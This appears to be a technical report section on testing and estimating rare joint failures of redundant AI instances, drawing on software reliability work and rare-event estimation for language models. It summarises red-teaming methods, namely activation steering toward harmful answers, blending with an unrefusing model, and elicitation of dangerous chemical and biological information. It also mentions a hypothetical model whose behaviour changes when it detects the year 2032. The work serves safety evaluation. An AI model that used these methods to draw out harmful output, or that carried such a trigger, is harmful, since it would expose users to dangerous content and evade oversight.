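To show with 95% confidence that a group of AI instances fails together on fewer than one in a million demands, a tester needs about three million graded demands without a joint failure. Measuring the rate, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, takes several times as many. Engineers had the same problem with flight-control software around 1990 and concluded that testing alone could not confirm the reliability that aircraft need. Evidence about a system's design can reduce the amount of testing needed, but only if it is strong. Checking the answers is expensive even though AI instances are cheap to run, and developers may replace a model before the test is complete.

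### From zero failures to an upper limit

Suppose a tester draws n independent demands from the operational profile, gives each one to every instance in a group, and sees no joint failure. If W is the group's true all-wrong rate, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − W)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of W at which this probability is only 5%:

(1 − W)^n = 0.05, so W ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no joint failures, the joint failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or below about 4.6/n with 99% confidence. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a program that handles 4,602 demands without failing, which supports a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 99% confidence. The calculation assumes that the tests represent actual use and that the grader recognises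 every failure.

If some joint failures occur, the usual way to bound their rate is the *Clopper-Pearson interval*. For k failures in n demands, its lower limit is the rate at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. The interval of 0.3% to 45% given earlier for one bad update in ten comes from this method.

| Joint failures in a million demands | 95% interval for the rate per million |
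|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

The limit for zero failures is 3.7 instead of 3 because the interval leaves 2.5% on each side, while the 3/n rule puts the whole 5% on one side.

Suppose two instances each fail once in 10,000 demands, with a beta factor of 0.1. They fail together once in 100,000 demands, so a tester needs about a million demands to see ten joint failures. The standard error of a count of ten is √10, or about 30% of the count. The 95% interval for the joint failure rate is about one in 208,000 demands to one in 54,000. Cutting the standard error to 10% would take 100 joint failures and ten million demands. Chen's mathematics test produced 17 all-wrong problems out of only 330 because the problems were hard.

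### A correlation near zero

A shared cause much rarer than the one in the earlier common-shock example barely raises the pairwise correlation. Suppose five copies of a model each fail independently on 1% of demands, and a shared cause makes all five fail on one demand in 100,000. Two copies then fail together on about 0.011% of demands, compared with 0.010% if they were independent. Their Pearson correlation is about 0.001, so the five copies have 4.98 effective votes.

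All five copies fail together by chance about once in ten billion demands. The shared cause makes them fail together once in 100,000 demands, 100,000 times as often.

In a test of a million demands, a given pair of copies would fail together about 110 times instead of 100. The tester could easily miss this difference, since chance alone moves the count up or down by about ten. But the same test would contain about ten demands on which all five copies failed, which independent copies would almost never produce. Counting failures of the whole group is therefore a far better way to detect the shared cause, provided the test is large enough. A benchmark with 10,000 questions would have about a 90% chance of containing no such failures, and no later analysis could recover the missing information.

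The effect of the shared cause depends on how the operator combines the answers. If the system fails only when all five copies do, the shared cause accounts for nearly all of its failures. If the system takes a majority vote of the five, it fails by chance about once in 100,000 demands, so the shared cause only doubles its failure rate.

### Why testing could not certify flight software

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that testing can't show that software meets the strictest safety targets. They took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or one every ten billion hours. A single system that met this target would run for over a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

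One failure is also too little evidence. In one of their examples, a test based on a single failure would, more than half the time, accept a system ten times worse than the target. A test based on three failures is much better at separating good systems from bad ones, but it would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Testing may still take impractically long if engineers repair each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a later version of the argument, considers a program whose failure probability fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed its first faults. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target. At ten inputs a second, finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

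Redundancy could reduce the testing needed if versions of a program failed independently. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million executions, and the system takes a majority vote. Running each version three million times without a failure would be enough to support that rate, and would take 35 days at one execution a second. If failures are independent, the vote fails about three times in a trillion executions, or once in 93 million hours at that speed.

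Butler and Finelli calculate that if failures aren't assumed to be independent, the voted system's probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. The true maximum is about half that, because a vote fails only when at least two versions do. To narrow this range, testers would have to measure joint failures directly. Two versions can't fail together more often than the voted system fails, so if the system may fail only once in a billion hours, each pair may fail together no more often than that, and testing a pair for such a low rate takes as long as testing the whole system.

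Testing that finds no joint failures can therefore be misleading. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. Independent versions would fail together only once in ten billion hours. Testers would have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure in 100 years of testing, and they might conclude that the versions are independent even though they fail together 1,000 times as often as independent versions would.

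Knight and Leveson could reject independence because their programs failed often enough to produce hundreds of joint failures. An experiment with much more reliable programs would probably produce none, which would neither refute nor confirm independence. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence but can't confirm it for ultra-reliable systems. They object to models that allow for some dependence for the same reason. For instance, a copula fitted to frequent failures may be inaccurate for rare ones, and only data on rare failures could show this.

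### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether other evidence could make up for the shortage of testing. They began with an engineer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their version of prior ignorance, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

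t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 but only a 0.1% chance of surviving a million.

An engineer with a stronger prior can conclude more, but most of the conclusion then comes from the prior. In one example, after seeing the program run for 1,000 hours, the engineer gives it an even chance of surviving a million. The chance under the prior was already 46%, so the test added four percentage points.

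Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a prior and found that each kind had limits. A company's record with earlier products helps only if the new product resembles them. Even then, if ten out of ten products met their targets, the probability that the next one will is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance of failure. Mathematical proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description that may omit something about the real world. Engineers can test a steel beam under loads heavier than it will ever carry, but software usually has no comparable load to increase, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs. Combining several kinds of evidence supports a somewhat stronger claim, but not one several orders of magnitude stronger.

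Operating history can provide some evidence of very high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that some complex products have been extremely reliable in use, such as American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. But this evidence is available only after many customers have relied on the product, and it can still be too weak to show that the product meets the strictest targets. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft might fly 100 million hours in 30 years. Even with no catastrophic failures, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 30 times the aviation target of one in a billion hours.

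Another difficulty is that experts can rarely justify a complete prior. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the expert states only one or two beliefs, and the analyst uses the least favourable prior that agrees with them. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% sure that a system fails on no more than 0.05% of demands. The table shows the highest failure probability compatible with this belief after a test with no failures. In the last column, the expert is also 90% sure that the system has no faults.

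| Failure-free demands | With the 99% belief only | With a 90% belief in perfection as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05% | 1.00% |
| 50 | 0.057% | 0.012% |
| 1,000 | 0.050% | 0.003% |

Before any test, the least favourable case assigns the remaining 1% of belief to a system that always fails. Fifty successes nearly rule that out, so the figure drops quickly. But without a belief in perfection, it can never fall below 0.05%, however long the test, because the expert claimed nothing better. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 failure-free demands alone would support only 0.3%, so any further improvement at that point depends on the expert being right.

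The belief that a program is perfect is easier to defend when the program is simple. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, define perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment. A large language model is unlikely to meet that definition, but a short program that blocks payments above a fixed limit might.

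Such a program can strengthen a redundant system without any assumption that failures are independent. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* credits the idea to earlier work by Littlewood and Rushby. If channel B may be perfect and the system fails only when both channels fail, then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is not perfect)

Suppose an AI reviewer misses one forbidden payment in 1,000, and the program that blocks such payments has a 1% chance of containing any fault. The chance that both miss a given forbidden payment is then at most 1 in 100,000. This bound assumes the worst case, in which a faulty program misses every forbidden payment the reviewer misses. It holds only if the reviewer's failure rate doesn't depend on whether the program is faulty. It also covers only what the program can check. For example, checking a payment against a limit doesn't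 show whether the invoice is genuine.

A designer can also reduce the reliability that the software needs. Bishop and colleagues describe the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B, which has a software-based protection system and a simpler hardware one. The software was originally supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the hardware system could support a stronger claim. At 99% confidence, this reduces the number of failure-free tests required from about 46,000 to 4,600. Later tests supported the weaker claim with high confidence.

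### Testing AI instances

An AI developer can run thousands of copies at once and complete three million demands in days. Butler and Finelli's later version makes an exception to their argument for systems that seldom act but are quick to test. At their target failure rate, if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing to reach its first expected failure, while one that handles one input a month needs only 16 days. The exception could help in testing an AI system that makes a few important decisions a year, if the tester has enough realistic cases.

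Running many copies on each demand also makes some joint failures easier to estimate. Suppose that on one demand in 10,000 each copy fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, and that copies never fail on other demands. Three copies then fail together about once in ten million demands. A tester who runs 30 copies on each of 100,000 demands would find most of the ten or so demands on which copies can fail, and could estimate the joint rate from them. If every copy instead always failed on one demand in ten million and on no others, the joint rate would be the same, but the test would have only a 1% chance of including such a demand, however many copies the tester ran.

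Grading can take far longer than running the models. If a person needs one minute per demand, grading three million takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in a short retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the grader now limit the conclusions more. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

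An AI grader is cheaper but may share the errors it is supposed to find. If it detects a share s of joint failures, the upper limit on the joint failure rate after n demands with no detected failures becomes 3/(sn). With s = 0.1, three million such demands support a limit of one in 100,000, compared with one in a million if the grader detected every joint failure. Estimating s requires a sample of joint failures found by other means, and these are scarce.

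Usage logs solve part of the problem, because a busy service may record a million real demands a day. But most are ungraded, and many come from the same users or concern the same event, so they aren't independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive conservative limits that allow for doubt about independence when a test produces no failures.

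The operational profile can also change after the test, which changes the joint failure rate, as in the earlier example of trick questions. In their study of chemical hazards, Tunctürk and colleagues varied the profile by letting the share of substances with a single hazard statement range from 5% to 35%. This increased the width of the estimated range for the vote's failure rate from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. The limited evidence about the models added more uncertainty than the varying profile did, but the researchers chose the range of profiles as an illustration.

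The profile is nearly useless for predicting how often failures will occur when attackers choose the inputs. A random test may never include an input that occurs once in a billion demands, but an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly, and it may work on every copy of the model. Three million random demands without a failure therefore put no upper limit on how often a deliberate attack will succeed.

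Old tests may not count for a new model version. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied this problem for self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They used the 2013 American fatality rate for human drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. Under conservative Bayesian inference, the distance falls to 69 million miles if engineers were already 90% sure that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers, but rises to 476 million if they were only 10% sure.

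Suppose the car has driven those 69 million miles and the company then updates it. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, all the old miles count and the new version needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and if they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. This is because their strong belief in the design applied to the old version, and they have only a weaker belief that the new one is no worse.

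Developers replace language models often, so they need good reasons for counting evidence from earlier versions toward a new one. A developer that grades 10,000 demands a day and replaces its model every six months grades about 1.8 million demands per version. If none of them shows a joint failure, those demands alone support the claim that the joint failure rate is below about one in 600,000, and by then the model is due for replacement.

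## Can rare joint failures be estimated without waiting for them?

Researchers can only partly estimate rare joint failures without waiting for them. They can estimate how often one model fails on a given input with 10 to 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling needs, and can sometimes forecast its worst failures from a small test. These methods were developed for single models, but several could cover joint failures if all the models receive the same inputs. Researchers can also measure joint failure directly by searching for failures that models share or by deliberately introducing a fault, but neither approach measures how often joint failure would occur in use. If they have already identified a rare kind of input, they can avoid most of the grading by multiplying the joint failure rate on those inputs by how often they occur.

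| Method | What it estimates | One model or several? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Failure rate on one input | One | A modified model fails in the ways the original would |
| Activation methods | How often random inputs produce a given output | One | A simple distribution describes the model's internal states |
| Extreme-value forecasts | The worst failure probability among many inputs | One | The trend among the worst test results continues |
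| Tail dependence | Whether the most extreme scores coincide | Two | The score measures closeness to failure |
| Search and transfer | How often B fails on inputs that defeat A | Two or more | The inputs found resemble failures in use |
| Shared-cause tests | Joint failure rate once a fault is present | Any number | The introduced fault resembles a real one |

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

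*Importance sampling* makes failures common by sampling from a modified model, and then corrects for the modification. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it to estimate the probability that a model answers a particular request harmfully:

1. They shift the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often.
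2. They keep the modified model close to the original by blending the two models' word probabilities, or by switching back to the original partway through each answer.
3. They sample k answers from the modified model, and a separate model judges which ones are harmful.
4. They count each harmful answer as p/q, where p is its probability under the original model and q its probability under the modified one. The sum of these weights divided by k is the estimate.

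Suppose the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the modified model half the time. About 500 of 1,000 answers from the modified model will be harmful, with an average weight of 0.0002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. A thousand answers from the original model would usually include no harmful ones. The method works badly if the modified model mostly fails in ways the original hardly ever would, because nearly all the weights are then close to zero and a few unusual answers determine the result.

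On 313 harmful requests to five small open models, the estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. At such low rates, the judge's accuracy matters greatly. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most probable answer, but with 10,000 sampled answers per request, the judge flagged at least one as harmful for 74% of requests. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm on 63% of requests.

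Each of these estimates is a value of the difficulty function θ(x) for one model and one input. If runs are independent once the input is fixed, averaging θ(x)^m over a sample of demands gives the joint failure rate of m copies, and averaging θ_A(x) × θ_B(x) gives the rate for two different models. Errors in the estimates also multiply, so if the estimates of θ(x) are twice the true values, the estimated joint failure rate of three copies is eight times the true rate.

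The choice of inputs can matter even more. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading prejudice, the original wording had an estimated failure probability of about one in a million for Phi-4 and one in 5,000 for Qwen2.5-7B. Multiplying these gives a joint failure rate of about two in ten billion. The same paraphrase was the riskiest for both models, at 19% and 45%, which implies a joint rate of about 9%. This is an extreme case picked from 25 paraphrases, but it shows that a joint rate measured on one wording may be of little use for predicting the rate on another.

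Several newer methods also try to reach rare answers with fewer samples.

- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They periodically move the sampling budget towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure.
- *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains why such answers are hard to identify. The ideal guide would be the probability that an unfinished answer will end in failure, but before the first word this is exactly the failure rate that the researcher wants to know.
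- Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a model with a version that no longer refuses requests. They measure how often several blends comply and extend the trend to the original model, assuming that the logarithm of the compliance rate follows a straight line.

Pernice and Aranguri needed up to 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling to tell which requests the original model would comply with at least once in 100,000 runs. This shows that the method ranks requests well, but not that its estimated rates are accurate. They note that it works with any pass-or-fail check. "All three instances failed" is such a check, so the method might estimate a joint failure rate directly if the straight line also holds for joint failures. They tested it on only one model.

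### Estimating from a model's internal states

The methods above look for rare answers to a fixed input. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the opposite problem, in which the inputs vary and the model always gives its most probable answer. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-tested Wu and Hilton's methods. The task was to estimate how often random text makes a particular token the model's first choice, when the true probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton had approximated the true values by running three tiny language models on about 4.3 billion random inputs, which produce only about four hits for the rarest tokens.

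Importance sampling over inputs often found no text that produced the rarest tokens, so its estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton's other approach, *quadratic logit decomposition*, extrapolates from activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. It splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder, so a thousand inputs provide a million artificial activations. But the method treats the part and the remainder as independent when they are only uncorrelated, and it overestimates the rarest probabilities.

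Parulekar and Liu propose *multilevel splitting*, which estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Each stage keeps the activations closest to producing the target token and generates variations on them for the next stage. If a tenth of the activations pass each stage, nine stages correspond to a probability of one in a billion. This method was less biased than quadratic logit decomposition, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which method did better depended on how heavily the researchers penalised underestimates. Multilevel splitting can also reach activations that no real text would produce, and nobody has shown that it works on large models.

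All of these estimates are for one model. A joint version could score each input by whichever model is furthest from failing, so the score reaches the threshold only when every model fails. It would have to use the models' activations on the same inputs, because recombining each model's activations separately would remove the dependence the method is meant to measure.

In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) argued that examining a model's internals is more promising than observing only its outputs. He gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. This trigger would be a severe common cause of failure, because every copy would encounter it at about the same time. However, the activation methods above still start from a sample of inputs, so they could easily miss a trigger that affects the model in a way no input in the sample does.

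### Extrapolating from the worst test results

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how badly a model will do on the worst of many queries from a much smaller test. They first estimate each query's *elicitation probability* p, the probability that a fresh run on that query shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, they assume that for the highest scores

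log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest test scores and extend it. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a.

This means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Then −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, and the method assumes that it will keep falling by a third with each further tenfold increase in n.

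| Share of queries | Elicitation probability at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on four Claude models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the information. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that percentage and the average error of 50 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low,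 which is more dangerous than being too high.

Angell and colleagues report that their estimates gave accurate forecasts, but on an easier test. They randomly split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests, using 30% for evaluation and 70% for checking the forecasts. Almost every request therefore probably had paraphrases in both sets, and the checking set was little more than twice as large as the evaluation set.

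The method can fail badly when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, studied a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. Especially effective prompts made up 0.32% of all prompts, so a test of 44 had an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. A forecast from a test without such prompts reflects only the ordinary ones. They also found that forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested on toxic prompts from real users.

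Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to fail more predictably. In the password game, this training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. But they trained and tested each model separately, so the result doesn't show whether two models trained this way would fail on the same prompts.

Forecasting joint failures requires both models' elicitation probabilities on the same queries. Suppose A and B each have a 50% chance of failing on their worst query. If they share the same worst query, they fail together on it 25% of the time. If B has a 0.1% chance of failing on A's worst query, they fail together on it 0.05% of the time. Separate forecasts for A and B would be identical in the two cases. An analyst could instead multiply the two probabilities for each query and fit the line to the products. The products might not follow a straight line even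 if each model's own scores do, so the analyst would have to check the forecast on a larger test.

### Do the extremes coincide?

Statisticians in fields such as finance and hydrology use the *tail dependence coefficient* to describe whether two quantities reach extreme values together. For two models, let each demand have a score for how close each model comes to failing. The coefficient is

λ = limit, as q approaches 0, of P(B's score is in its highest share q | A's score is in its highest share q)

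If λ is 0.35, B also has an extreme score on 35% of the demands where A's scores are most extreme, however extreme those scores are, whereas if λ is 0, that share shrinks to zero as the scores become more extreme.

Right-or-wrong data can't determine λ. In the earlier comparison of measures, models A and B were each wrong on 10% of questions, and B was wrong on 40% of those A got wrong. The table shows two ways this dependence could continue among more extreme scores, one using a Gaussian copula and the other a Gumbel copula, which has tail dependence.

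| Highest share of scores (q) | Gaussian copula | Gumbel copula | Independent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.001 |
| Limit (λ) | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

A table of right and wrong answers supplies only the first row, because it doesn't show which of A's 100 errors were narrow misses and which were extreme. More questions would make the 0.40 more precise but wouldn't add a second row.

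With continuous scores, an analyst can rank the demands by each model's score, take the k highest from each ranking and calculate the share that appears on both lists. Repeating this with smaller values of k shows whether the share is falling towards zero. With 10,000 demands, the two lists of the 100 highest scores would have about 20 demands in common under the Gaussian copula and 35 under the Gumbel copula. The 95% intervals for those shares, 13% to 29% and 26% to 45%, barely overlap. For the ten highest scores, the expected overlap is one demand under the Gaussian copula and three or four under the Gumbel, which are too close to tell apart. No finite sample reaches the limit, so any estimate of λ assumes that the pattern continues beyond the data.

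Elicitation probabilities are suitable scores, although running each model five times per demand gives only six possible values and many ties. Joint failure can be non-negligible even when λ is zero, as it is for the Gaussian copula. In the 0.1% row, the two models' extreme scores coincide 100 times as often under that copula as they would under independence.

### Searching for failures that transfer

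A tester can also look for inputs that defeat one model and then try them on others. This is an efficient way to find joint failures because every joint failure of A and B is also a failure of A. The share of A's failures that recur in B, often called the *transfer rate*, estimates P(B fails | A fails). Multiplying it by A's failure rate in use gives the joint failure rate:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails | A fails)

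The share of A's discovered failures that B also fails on, the transfer rate, is a reliable estimate only if those failures are typical of A's failures in use, which they rarely are. Suppose 90% of A's failures in use involve ambiguous dates and 10% involve garbled text. B fails on 10% of the ambiguous-date cases and 80% of the garbled-text cases, so the true conditional failure rate is 17%. If garbled text is easier to search for and makes up 90% of the failures found, the measured transfer rate is 73%. A search that exploits quirks specific to A would have the opposite bias and make B look safer than it is.

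Jones and colleagues note that searches can find failures too rare to occur in use and miss others by looking in the wrong place. A tester who knows how common each kind of failure is in use can remove the first bias by weighting the transfer rates by those frequencies, which in this example would bring the estimate back to 17%. Weighting cannot correct for kinds of failure that the search missed.

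Transfer rates also depend on direction, as the run with Grok 4.5 showed, so a test should start from failures of the model being checked (A) and measure how often they transfer to the checker (B). It should also give the same inputs to fresh copies of A. If A fails on only half of them the second time, some of its original failures were due to chance, and a 40% transfer rate to B is nearly as high as the 50% rate for another copy of A.

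### Changing one shared component at a time

A tester who suspects a particular common cause can introduce it deliberately. The steps are the same for a system prompt, a tool, a data source or an update:

1. Run all the instances on a set of demands under normal conditions and count how often they all fail.
2. Repeat the run without changing anything, to see how much the count varies by chance.
3. Change one shared component, such as replacing a current document with an outdated one, and run the same demands again.
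4. Compare the joint failure rates, keeping the instances from seeing one another's output so that errors can't spread.

Suppose three instances all fail on 5 of 500 demands with the current document and on 155 of 500 with the outdated one. The fault then raises the joint failure rate from 1% to 31% (95% interval 27% to 35%). The 31% rate applies only while the fault is present.

The operator has to estimate how often the fault occurs from other records, and this estimate is usually the weaker of the two. If the document was out of date twice last year, the 95% interval for the long-run rate is 0.24 to 7.2 times a year. If each episode affects 1,000 demands, the fault adds an estimated 600 joint failures a year, but the true number could be from about 70 to 2,200. Testing more demands would hardly narrow that range.

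Jones and colleagues came close to this kind of test when they varied the system prompt of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They generated 100,000 prompts for different jobs and personalities and measured how likely the model was to choose options such as seeking power under each one. From small samples of prompts, they forecast the highest probability among many more. The average error was 0.05, and 0.14 on questions where no sampled prompt made the unwanted choice more likely than not. The experiment used multiple-choice questions and one model, so it doesn't show how often instances that share a bad prompt would act badly together in real work.

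Changing one component at a time can miss faults that appear only when two components change. A new prompt may work with the old version of a tool, and the old prompt with the new version, but the new prompt and new version may fail together. Testing every pair of changes soon becomes a lot of work. Ten components make 45 pairs, so a tester might start with the pairs the operator plans to update at the same time.

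### Multiplying an input's frequency by its joint failure rate

If a known kind of input causes many of the joint failures, a tester can estimate its contribution in two parts:

joint failures from this kind of input = share of demands of this kind × joint failure rate within it

Suppose a company suspects that handwritten corrections on invoices cause all three of its AI instances to fail. It sorts 100,000 logged invoices and finds 20 with such corrections. It then collects another 200 invoices with handwritten corrections and runs the instances on them. All three fail on 30 of the 200.

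| Quantity | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of invoices with corrections | 20 of 100,000 | 0.020% | 0.012%–0.031% |
| All three fail on a corrected invoice | 30 of 200 | 15% | 10%–21% |
| Joint failures from corrected invoices | product | 30 per million | 17–52 per million |

The interval for the product combines the relative errors of the two estimates. The squared relative error is about 1/20, or 0.050, for the share of invoices and 0.85/30, or 0.028, for the joint failure rate. These sum to 0.078, and the square root is a relative standard error of 28%. The 95% limits, calculated on a logarithmic scale, are the estimate divided by and multiplied by e^(1.96 × 0.28), or 1.73. The share of invoices contributes more of the uncertainty, so sorting more logs would narrow the interval more than collecting more corrected invoices.

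Plain testing would need about 430,000 graded invoices to estimate a joint failure rate of 30 per million this precisely. The company grades only 200 here, but it also has to sort 100,000, which a simple program may be able to do. If corrections become three times as common, the company can triple the estimate without retesting the instances, as long as the new corrections are similar to the old ones.

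The estimate depends on the 200 invoices being typical. If employees wrote the corrections for the test, their handwriting might be easier or harder to read than real suppliers' handwriting, and the interval wouldn't reflect this.

The estimate also leaves out joint failures on all other invoices. If the company grades 20,000 of those and finds no joint failures, the joint failure rate on them could still be as high as 150 per million, five times the estimate for corrected invoices. The total could therefore be anywhere from about 17 to 200 per million. The company would have to grade many more ordinary invoices to lower the upper end, or find another kind of input that all three instances get wrong.
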